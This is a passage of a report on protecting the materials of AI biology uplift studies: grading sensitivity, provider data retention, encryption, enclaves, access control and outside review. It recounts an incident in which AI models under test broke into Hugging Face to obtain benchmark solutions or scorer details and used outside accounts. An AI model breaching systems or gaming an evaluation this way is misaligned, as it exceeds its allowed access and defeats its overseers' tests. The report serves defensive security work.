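Applied literally, the scheme misgrades written protocols. BDL-0 covers every type of data not named in the other levels, and those levels don't name written procedures, rubrics or novices' plans. Nearly everything from an uplift study in biology would therefore be open to all, and a BDL-0 grade for a reference protocol would show only that the other levels don't cover it. The scheme doesn't cover chemistry at all. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern isn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude,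 but most uplift studies test general chatbots.

The controls are more useful than the levels, since a firm can keep an audit log or require a hardware key for any kind of file. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that the staff who check what leaves a trusted research environment should block usable protocols as well as dangerous genetic sequences. So they regard some written procedures as hazardous, even though their levels don't cover them.

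A set of categories from SecureBio fits prose better. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide questions that people might put to a chatbot into three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** covers a few very dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with general users. Even biosecurity specialists would need extra vetting.
- **Biomedical DURC** covers "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research with notable potential for misuse. Verified scientists could have access.
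- **Related Biology** covers harmless subjects and basic facts about risky ones, which models should always answer.

Fifteen experts wrote the 542 questions, which then went through three rounds of review and needed everyone's approval. Because the sets are defined by topic, a team can also use them to classify a page of text. A textbook procedure would belong in Related Biology, and the reference protocol for a dangerous step would belong in one of the two restricted sets. However, Marshall and colleagues designed the sets for single questions, and a rubric is a long list of points, each of which might be common knowledge when read alone.

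### Why a collection may need a higher grade

Suppose baking sourdough takes ten steps and a novice's plan has a 30% chance of getting each step right. The chance that one plan gets every step right is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If a thief steals 20 such plans, the chance that at least one gets a particular step right is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%. The chance that the 20 plans together contain a correct version of all ten steps is about 99%.

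The real figure would be lower, because novices tend to fail at the same hard steps. The thief also wouldn't know which version of each step was correct without the score sheets. Submissions and score sheets are therefore more sensitive together than apart, which is a good reason to store them separately. The task sheet in the table likewise belongs in Tier 1 only if the memo on the choice of procedure is stored elsewhere.

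Two of the schemes allow to some extent for a collection being more sensitive than its individual items. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one example question from a benchmark, with any hazardous details removed, but keeping whole private datasets in Tier 3. Bloomfield and colleagues want the quantity of data to help determine its level. They would let a Pathogen Data Board, which they hope the US Congress will create, set the amounts. None of the schemes yet includes a number of submissions or rubric points at which a collection becomes more sensitive.

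Without such a number, the firm in the example study can grade folders as well as files. A folder should have at least the grade of its most sensitive item, and someone should consider whether the contents together need a higher one. Each of the ten internet-only submissions might then be fit to publish while the full set stays restricted. This approach would sometimes be overcautious, and withhold material other researchers could have learned from.

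### Who decides when author and reviewer disagree?

Experts can disagree widely about how risky a document is. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) gives an example from James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. His company and Microsoft drafted a report on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and had reviewers assess the risks of publishing it. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. Diggans found that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. He added that there was no safe way to find out who was right, since that would mean making the proteins and testing whether they worked as weapons.

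At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, reported that his reviewers had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. The comparison is weak evidence because the two companies were reviewing different things, but asking reviewers a precise question probably prevents some disputes.

Under RAND's framework, the lead researcher proposes a grade and the organisation's leaders decide. In difficult cases, the leaders can convene a review board of internal and outside experts, which can advise but not overrule them. This makes someone accountable for the decision, but it also means that an organisation judges its own work, and Atanda and colleagues recognise that self-regulation can fall short. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements about its tiers.

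Bloomfield and colleagues would give the organisation less power. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. A researcher who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. They want the deadline because the committees that control access to genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. Those committees' decisions are also hard to appeal. The full system would need new legislation, but a firm could adopt the deadline and the appeal without it.

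Suppose the rubric's author in the example study wants a lower sensitivity grade so that the two graders can work on their own laptops, and a reviewer objects. RAND's rule would leave the decision to the leaders, but three organisations are involved: the firm that employs the author, the company that owns the model and is paying for the study, and the government partner, which knows most about the threat. Their contract should name one person to decide.

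When reviewers disagree about an item's grade, the item should keep the higher grade until the person settling the dispute has decided. The contract should set a deadline for that decision, such as five working days, because otherwise the more cautious reviewer could keep the higher grade in place by continuing to object. The firm and the company could agree on an expert whom neither employs to hear appeals.

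Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions keep a log of their decisions and the reasons for them. The log would help the firm grade its next rubric consistently, but it would also show which documents the experts considered most dangerous and why, so it needs as high a grade as those documents.

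## Where is the material stored, and how is it protected?

Before the firm in the example study decides how to protect its files, it needs to map where they end up. The map should include places where nobody chose to store them, such as a personal cloud account that a grader's laptop backs up to every night. A high sensitivity grade does little to protect a rubric if the laptop uploads it there.

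### Following one submission

Suppose a participant in the model group is planning a sourdough loaf, which again stands in for the dangerous subject. She makes notes in a shared online document, which saves old versions as she types. She twice pastes her draft into the chat window and asks the model what is wrong with it. The model's servers log the exchange. A safety filter flags it and puts another copy in a queue for staff who review possible misuse. Meanwhile, software on her study laptop records the screen.

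A participant submits her plan through the company's web page, which logs it and passes it to the company's file store. The store backs up overnight. One page looks incomplete, so a facilitator emails the plan to a colleague, which puts copies in two mailboxes. Both graders download it. When the study ends, the company copies everything to an archive but forgets to delete the working folders.

There are now 12 copies of her plan or a draft of it, up from the five counted earlier, and the firm deliberately created only a few of them.

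| Place | Control that limits the copy | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | Accounts owned by the study, with sharing by link turned off | Old versions of the text |
| Model provider's logs | Zero-retention terms, or the company's own logging settings | Flagged exchanges and features that save data |
| Safety-review queue | Written agreement beforehand on who reads flagged study traffic | The reviewers themselves |
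| Screen recording | Recording the names of programs and websites instead of images | Search terms that appear in web addresses |
| Submission page | Passing the plan on without logging its contents | Error reports, which may include the text |
| File store | One restricted folder per type of document | Anyone with permission to open the folder |
| Email | Sending a link that requires a login, never the file | Text that someone pastes into a message |
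| Grader's laptop | Reading in a workspace that blocks downloads | Photographs and retyping |
| Backup | Encryption with a key stored elsewhere | Backups the firm doesn't know about |
| Archive | Moving files instead of copying them | Copies outside the firm |

Some of these controls reduce the information available to researchers. The Active Site trial recorded a list of programs and websites. Such a list contains far less hazardous text than a video of the screen, but it may not show that a participant copied an answer from a phone. A firm could use video for the first few sessions to check that its rules against cheating work, then switch to the list.

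The firm should ban all emailing of this material. Mailboxes synchronise with phones and home computers, so one attachment can become five or six copies on devices the firm doesn't own.

### What model providers keep

The company in the example study runs its own model and can decide what its servers log. Other providers' terms matter when the company tests a competitor's model for comparison, or when a grader asks a commercial chatbot to check a plan. Several providers offer "zero data retention", under which they don't store prompts and replies after answering. The company still has to keep transcripts for its analysis, so only the provider's copy is eliminated. Zero data retention terms also have exceptions for content that looks dangerous, and an uplift study in biology would produce a lot of such content.

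By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and even then some features, including file uploads, saved conversations and OpenAI's tool for running evaluations, store data until the customer deletes it.

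OpenAI can also, with written notice, withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It can then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it. The clause is presumably aimed at people who misuse models, but an evaluation firm's traffic would be hard for a classifier to distinguish from theirs.

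According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, zero retention doesn't cover prompts sent in batches or uploaded files. Anthropic keeps the batched prompts for 29 days and the files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Zero-retention customers can still use both features, so a programmer at the firm who switches to batches to get through the questions faster would create a 29-day copy without seeing a warning.

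If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years, whatever retention terms the customer has. Anthropic also keeps the classifier's scores, even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. An older Anthropic help page gives a limit of seven years for these scores when someone violates its usage policy. The scores matter much less than a flagged transcript because they contain no protocols.

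The strictest retention terms apply to the models that researchers most want to test. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic keeps their prompts and replies for at least 30 days because some misuse can be seen only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily get zero retention with the Fable models, but only for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw the option. It is unclear whether an uplift study that a firm runs for someone else would qualify.

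By default, no one at Anthropic can read these retained conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example when a filter has flagged the content, with each access recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. This is a reasonable safeguard for a review queue, but the reviewers work for the provider, so the firm's own rules on who may read a transcript don't bind them. The firm should tell the provider about the study beforehand and agree on what happens to flagged exchanges.

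Google may log prompts to most of its own models for up to 90 days when a classifier detects suspicious activity. Customers with a master agreement rather than the standard online terms are exempt by default. For the most capable of the other developers' models it sells access to, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the developer approves an exemption.

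Anthropic tells customers who use its Covered Models through Google that the retained data stays in Google's cloud, but Google tells customers that they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both statements could be true if Anthropic examines the data without copying it. A firm with sensitive transcripts should get written confirmation of whether Anthropic copies the data.

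Search creates further copies. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that when a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores queries derived from the prompts for up to three days, and customers can't turn this off. Google recommends a different search product to customers who need zero retention. Many of its models also cache data for up to 24 hours unless the customer disables caching. Search engines also receive everything typed into them by participants who have only the internet, although a list of queries reveals much less than a finished plan.

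Both OpenAI and Anthropic are now introducing systems that monitor for misuse while the customer controls the stored text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that searches for patterns across related conversations and reports only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI's staff. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure. An option still in development in August 2026 would instead keep it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer has.

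Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a similar plan, to be phased in from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, and alerts go to them instead of Anthropic's reviewers. The automated checks look for attempts to develop biological capabilities, among other things, so an evaluation firm should expect many alerts about its own participants. The firm would also have another store of transcripts to protect and add to the map.

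### Keys and access logs

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. Its protection depends on who has the key. Cloud services commonly encrypt the files they store but keep the keys themselves. This protects the files if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but not if an intruder takes over the service or an employee with access to the keys is dishonest.

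If a firm manages its own encryption key, it can make its files unreadable after a break-in by disabling the key. But the key may not cover every copy. Google doesn't use customers' keys for its abuse-monitoring logs or support them for the cached data it writes to disk, so those copies would stay readable.

Two organisations can also share control of a file. The simplest way is for the firm to store the encrypted rubric while the company holds the key, so a thief who breaks into only one of them can't read it. They can also split the key itself. Suppose the key is a single digit, 7. The firm picks a random digit, say 4, and keeps it. The company gets the difference, 3, and whoever split the key deletes the original. Adding the two shares, and ignoring any tens, gives 7 again. A thief who steals the 4 learns nothing about the key, because the other share, and therefore the key, could still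 be any digit from 0 to 9. The same method works for keys of realistic length.

Splitting the key between two organisations is a good way to protect an archive that people open once a year. It would be a nuisance during grading, when two people need the rubric every day, and it doesn't protect a file while it is open on someone's screen. If either organisation loses its share of the key, no one can decrypt the file, so each needs to keep a spare copy of its share in a safe. Submissions and score sheets, which the firm should already be storing separately, also need separate keys. Encryption can also affect whether sending a file abroad counts as an export.

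An access log records who opened which file and when. In the example study, two graders read 20 submissions each, so the log should show about 40 openings, plus some for rereading. If it shows 300 in one night, something is wrong. Someone has to check the log or set up an alert to notice this in time. Otherwise the log is useful only after a theft, for working out what was taken.

People whose file access is logged shouldn't be able to edit the log. It should identify files by number, because titles such as "Why beginners fail at step 4" would reveal part of the threat memo. If a grader opens each file once, as the job requires, and photographs the screen, even a good log won't show the photographing.

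### Three storage arrangements

None of the five recent uplift studies reports using an offline machine or an enclave, so the comparison below is based on how each arrangement works rather than on experience from those studies.

| Arrangement | Best use in the example study | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Offline machine | Threat memo, reference protocol, archive | Theft of the machine, copying by someone in the room, loss of files if it breaks |
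| Restricted cloud workspace | Submissions, score sheets, rubric during grading | Photographs of the screen, mistakes in the settings, a break-in at the cloud provider |
| Secure enclave | Automated scoring with secret questions and a secret model | Leaks through the results, flaws in the chip, anything that participants or human graders see |

An offline machine has no connection to any network. It might be a laptop with an encrypted disk and no wireless hardware, kept in a locked room. Nobody can access it remotely, and its files can't end up in a cloud backup by accident.

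The offline machine's weak point is moving files in and out, because each memory stick used for this is another copy that someone can lose. The firm can limit the risk by using two numbered, encrypted sticks that never leave the room. The machine also can't send an alert when someone opens 300 files, so a person has to check its log on site. Graders have to travel to the machine too. That might be acceptable for two graders and 20 short plans, but for a study as large as Gupta and colleagues', bringing all the graders to one room would probably have been impossible.

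A restricted cloud workspace lets the grader view the plan on a remote desktop but not download, print or copy it. The trusted research environments described earlier work similarly. If the graders use such a workspace and the company's web page passes submissions on without logging their contents, the 100 copies counted earlier fall to 40, one in the store and one in the backup for each submission. The 40 possible copies in graders' personal cloud accounts are also eliminated.

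A grader can still photograph the screen. The workspace can display the reader's name faintly across each page, which discourages photography and helps to trace a leaked photo, but the name will not appear in a copy that a grader retypes. Short documents are the hardest to protect, because a grader can photograph a two-page rubric in a few seconds but would need days to photograph 700 plans. This is a reason to show graders only the part of the rubric they are using.

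The cloud workspace's security also depends on its administrators, who can usually change the settings or grant themselves access. The firm could require two people to approve any change and send the log to the company, where the firm's administrators can't delete it.

A secure enclave addresses a different problem. The company may not want the firm to have a copy of its unreleased model, and the firm may not want the company to see its questions and rubric, partly because the company could then train the model on them. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read it. A test would run as follows:

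1. The firm and the company write a program that runs the test, and both inspect it.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed fingerprint of it, a short code that would be different if anyone had changed the program.
3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint. The company then sends the enclave the key to its encrypted model, and the firm sends the key to its encrypted questions and rubric.
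4. The program puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a total score.

Each side can keep its data private from the other, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and their own review of the program.

The results can also reveal the rubric. Suppose the company can submit any answer and get back a total score. It submits a good sourdough plan and scores 10, then deletes the sentence about not using the starter straight from the fridge and scores 9. It now knows one point of the rubric, and with enough attempts it could work out the rest. The program should therefore accept only the model's own answers, limit the number of runs and report averages over many questions.

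Enclaves suit benchmarks better than uplift studies, because a benchmark doesn't need people to read anything. In an uplift study, participants see the tasks and human graders usually read the plans. The firm could still run the model in an enclave during the sessions, so that the model's provider never received the participants' prompts. The provider would then have no logs of the sessions, but it also couldn't monitor them for misuse, so the firm would have to watch for participants with bad intentions.

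For a study of 20 people, a restricted workspace for grading and an offline machine for the few most dangerous documents would probably be enough. An enclave takes specialist work to set up, but is worth considering when a company refuses to share a model or a firm refuses to share its questions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

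Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, to measure their maximum capability. The models inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions and took test solutions from its production database.

Investigators disagree somewhat about the motive for the attack. OpenAI described the models as extremely focused on finding a solution to the benchmark. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing answer keys.

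If METR's reading is right, a team that secures the answers but leaves its scoring program and grading notes on an ordinary server has protected too few files. Beam's search for grading files, described earlier, also suggests this.

The break-in shows that a model under test can reach evaluation material held by another company, and that keeping the storage location secret may not help much if the model can guess it. However, the incident concerned a hacking benchmark, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI reports that the agents took material from an uplift study in biology or chemistry. Models trying to pass a test also have different aims from a person trying to build a weapon. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, in three incidents.

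Stolen material can also spread to other companies' services. In an update a week after its first announcement, OpenAI reported that the models had got into four accounts on other online services during the incident and had used one of them to store data. The update doesn't specify what data. If graded submissions were copied this way, the firm would have to find and remove copies held by businesses that didn't know about the study.

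The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. A small evaluation firm is unlikely to have someone on call at all hours, which is another reason to keep the most dangerous documents offline.

Hugging Face also had trouble with its investigation because the commercial AI models it first tried, to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, blocked its requests. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. An evaluation firm working out which protocols a thief had taken could meet the same refusals, and every file it pasted into a commercial chatbot might leave another copy in the provider's logs. The firm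 would be better off installing an open-weight model on an offline machine in advance.

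## Who may read the material?

Some people at the firm in the example study have to read the files to do their jobs, however well the firm protects its storage. Under need-to-know, the firm decides who may read each document based on their assigned work, not their rank. Even an employee who has been trusted for ten years can't open the rubric unless she is grading with it.

Vetting checks whether someone is trustworthy, for example by calling a former employer. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to pass information on, and it gives the firm grounds to sue if the person breaks it. None of these safeguards determines which documents a person needs. The study's statistician could pass vetting, hold a clearance and sign an agreement, and still have no need to see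 the reference protocol.

Need-to-know access limits the damage when another safeguard fails. A dishonest grader can leak only the material he has read, and an intruder who steals the statistician's password gets a table of scores but none of the written material.

### When vetting fails

Vetting can be weak when a company leaves it to outside vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably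 have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors.

The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording flagged exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that didn't come from its own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and found no clear misuse.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The contractors had presumably passed whatever checks their employers made. Restricting each contractor's key to their assigned model would have done more to stop them than another background check.

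A firm that needs only two graders can vet them itself. Participants are harder to vet because someone who wants to build a weapon has a good reason to volunteer for an uplift study, especially one that offers a model without safeguards. The firm can confirm volunteers' identities and ask why they applied, but if it accepts only people with spotless references, its novices may no longer resemble the people in the threat model.

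The firm may also have to pass a check before it can use a model without these filters. In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted customers who wanted such models, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how it protected information.

### Need-to-know at a working evaluator

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the evaluation organisation applies the rule. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or read its outputs. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know which model it is.

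New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about easy mistakes, such as putting sensitive details in the title of a calendar event, which appears on the screen outside the meeting room. Another mistake is confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. Staff log slips and near-misses and review each one.

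METR's strictest controls protect facts about developers' unreleased models. Its own tasks and methods circulate more widely inside the organisation, and it eventually publishes much of that work. A firm that runs uplift studies in biology would instead need to apply its strictest controls to its own study material. It might let all its staff know which model it is testing, but it should restrict the rubric to the people who use it.

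### Who needs what in the example study

| Role | Needs to read | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Task sheet, own notes and transcript | Rubric, reference protocol, graders' comments |
| Task writer | The relevant part of the threat memo, task sheet, reference protocol | Submissions, transcripts |
| Grader | Submissions without names, the part of the rubric in use | Threat memo, transcripts, list of who had the model |
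| Statistician | Coded scores and groups | Any text written by participants or experts |
| Safeguards engineer | Transcripts in which the model gave dangerous help | Rubric, submissions |
| Executive | Findings, their limits, options for a decision | Protocols, rubric, transcripts |
| Outside reviewer | Threat memo, rubric, a sample of graded submissions | Copies to take away |

Participants will want to know how they did. Even a score without comments is risky, because a participant who gets a high one learns that his plan is good. The firm can give everyone the group averages instead.

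The safeguards engineer works for the company and has to stop the model from giving the same help again. A summary such as "the model was useful at step 4" isn't enough to test a filter, so the engineer needs the transcripts. The engineer doesn't need the rubric, which the firm may want to withhold from the company. The firm can number the transcripts in order of urgency without explaining the order.

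SecureBio has a similar rule for the private evaluations it runs for developers. It doesn't give developers the solutions or scoring information, and it reports only overall statistics so that they can't identify particular tasks and train for them. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that it doesn't share with anyone outside the organization. The drawback is that a developer who suspects a mistake in the answer key can't check it.

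The company's chief executive has to decide whether to release the model, so she needs to know how much it helped novices and how certain that result is. She doesn't need to be able to follow the procedure. If she doubts the finding, she can have another expert read the rubric. Because executives are the hardest people to refuse, the contract should put one person in charge of the study material and give that person the authority to deny her access.

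### Splitting the work

If two graders each mark 20 whole plans, both learn the entire rubric. Suppose the plans are for sourdough and have ten steps. The firm could instead hire four graders, with one pair marking steps 1 to 5 and the other marking steps 6 to 10. Each half still gets two independent marks, so the firm can still measure how far graders agree. The total amount of reading stays the same, at 80 half-plans instead of 40 whole ones. No grader sees a complete protocol, but four people now know half of it, instead of two people knowing all of it.

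Dividing the steps among graders may not improve security if the hazardous knowledge is concentrated in one step. If nine of the steps are widely published and novices fail only at step 4, the two people who grade step 4 still see nearly everything hazardous. The firm would then do better to assign step 4 to its two most trusted graders and hire others for the rest.

Grading by section can also miss mistakes that involve two sections. A novice might make a very wet dough in step 3 and choose a baking time for a dry one in step 9, and each step would look reasonable by itself. The firm can tell whoever marks step 9 how wet the dough is without showing them the rest of step 3. But if a procedure has many such links, someone has to read the whole plan. The firm can test beforehand whether this is necessary by marking a few practice plans both ways and comparing the totals.

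The statistician is easier to keep away from hazardous text. She needs a table with 20 rows, one for each participant, with a code, a group labelled A or B, and the scores. The column headings should be numbers, just as the access log should identify files by number, so that she can see that almost everyone failed item 4 without knowing what item 4 is. If a score looks wrong, she can ask the person who runs the grading to check it.

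A protocol's author and the expert who checks it still have to see the whole protocol. The firm should be able to list these people by name.

### Granting, reviewing and ending access

A request for access should name the item, the task that requires it and the date when the task ends. The person in charge of the material should approve it, rather than the applicant's manager, who has a deadline to meet and will be inclined to agree. Access should expire on the end date unless someone renews it. If the firm forgets to renew a grader's access, her work may be interrupted, but that is a smaller problem than leaving her with access she no longer needs.

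METR makes most access changes as people start and finish work, and uses periodic reviews to catch any it missed. In the example study, a monthly review would mean comparing who can open each folder with who is now working on it. Universities have similar rules for sensitive research data. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data*, a guide to data from the US National Institutes of Health, tells researchers to limit access to approved project staff and warns that the terms may also cover transfers, incident reports and the return of data.

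Suppose one of the graders is a contractor and leaves after marking 12 of the 20 plans. On her last day, the firm should:

- disable her account and end any session that is still open
- cancel sharing links and API keys, and change any password she shared with others
- collect her laptop, memory sticks and printed pages
- ask her to sign a statement listing any copies she made elsewhere

When a reader supplied by an agency leaves, the agency may know well before the firm does. The contract should require the agency to tell the firm the same day.

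These measures don't erase what someone who has read the material remembers, and a two-page rubric is short enough to learn by heart. The reader's confidentiality agreement therefore has to outlast their contract, and it should also cover their next job, which may be writing a rubric for a competing developer.

### The Microsoft and IBBIS programme

Researchers who had no part in a study may also ask for its material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a programme for handling such requests. In computer-based studies, Microsoft's researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the toxin ricin, so that DNA-synthesis companies' screening systems failed to recognise them. This appears to be the work whose publication divided James Diggans's reviewers. Microsoft and its partners worked confidentially for ten months to find and fix the weakness. They delayed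 publishing the research until the fixes were in wide use, and it appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, manages access to the sensitive data and code. The material is divided into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most critical software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts judges each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

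The programme also has terms for lifting restrictions when a risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and distribution in perpetuity. Evaluation firms could learn from this, because a project's files usually outlast its budget. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft believes was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard. Microsoft's account doesn't include the number of requests the committee has received or approved.

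IBBIS's system suits data that other researchers want to build on. Someone designing a better screening system, for example, can test it repeatedly on the redesigned proteins. Outsiders who ask about an uplift study mostly want to verify it by checking whether the rubric covers the right steps and whether the graders applied it fairly. To do that, they only need to read the documents once and report what they find. Sending the rubric to ten such people through IBBIS's system would create ten more copies to protect.

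In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) argue that controlling access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool. This works well when the tool runs on its developer's servers, but once readers have downloaded a rubric, nobody can see what they do with it.

The IBBIS committee is meant to admit only legitimate scientists doing relevant research, but a good verifier might be a statistician with no record in biology or a persistent critic of the company. The programme would better suit another evaluation firm that wants to repeat the study on a different model, since that firm would need the whole rubric for months.

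### Who will find the mistakes?

The main objection to narrow access is that it hides errors. An expert may rank the wrong obstacle as the hardest, or graders may be too strict, and the company may then declare its model safe because of a mistake that no outsider can find. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours complained that a few people had used information hazards to gain great influence in biosecurity. The expert thought these people were wrong too often to deserve so much trust, judging by the reasoning the expert could check, and suspected severe mistakes in their threat models.

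Another expert defended secrecy by pointing out that in the early 1940s even the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was a closely guarded secret. That is a good argument for restricting a threat memo, but not for hiding how many graders a company used or how often they agreed.

Outsiders can find some mistakes from public information. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers, who had only public evidence, agreed that the conclusion was probably right. But they estimated that the human participants in one test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score might understate its ability. They based this estimate on published time limits, prices and wages, and read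 nothing hazardous to make it.

The reviewers couldn't check the expert judgments that most of the conclusion depended on. Fewer than ten experts may have been involved, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't disclosed any outside assessment of this evidence. The reviewers called for a third party to receive all the non-public data, ask the company follow-up questions and then publish a conclusion.

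On-site reading would meet much of this request without creating more copies. In the example study, a reviewer could visit the firm, read the rubric and threat memo on the offline machine, and mark a sample of the submissions herself. If the graders misjudged 5 of the 20 submissions and she picks 8 at random, she has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 5. She has to choose the sample herself, and she needs the full list of participants to check that no submission is missing. She should read all of the threat memo, because one wrong assumption in it could undermine the whole study.

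A reviewer also needs to be free to publish an unfavorable verdict. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of the next report, on the risks of automating AI research, it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. The problems included the sample size and framing of a survey. A similar weakness could easily affect a biology uplift study with a few graders.

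### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's but answer to an outside organisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

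On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks and company hardware, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, for example of dangerous instructions, as appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse* reports. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

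METR, a generalist reviewer, has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, which specializes in biology and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest. It can carry out only a narrowly defined investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

A careless paragraph about biology could do real harm, which is a reason for stricter rules in that field. But a right to remove hazardous details would also guard against that harm, and Anthropic already has that right with METR. The approval rule is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own principles for assessing models, which give developers no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings.

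OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the access falls well short of an employee's. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits who they may talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

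The four projects are about whether models behave as their developers intend and whether safeguards would catch them if they didn't, so they will do little for anyone who doubts an uplift study in biology or chemistry. Some of Apollo's terms would still be worth copying. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

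The company in the example study could offer its reviewer the same terms. It should probably let someone else choose her, because experts quoted by CNA worry about Anthropic and OpenAI picking their own evaluators. The government partner could choose her if it has no stake in the model's release.

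## When do US export controls apply?

Two sets of federal regulations restrict who may receive certain technical information, and they apply inside an office in San Francisco as well as at the border. The firm in the example study could therefore break US law by showing the rubric to its British and Indian employees, even if it had vetted them both and assigned them to grading. Violations can bring civil and criminal penalties.

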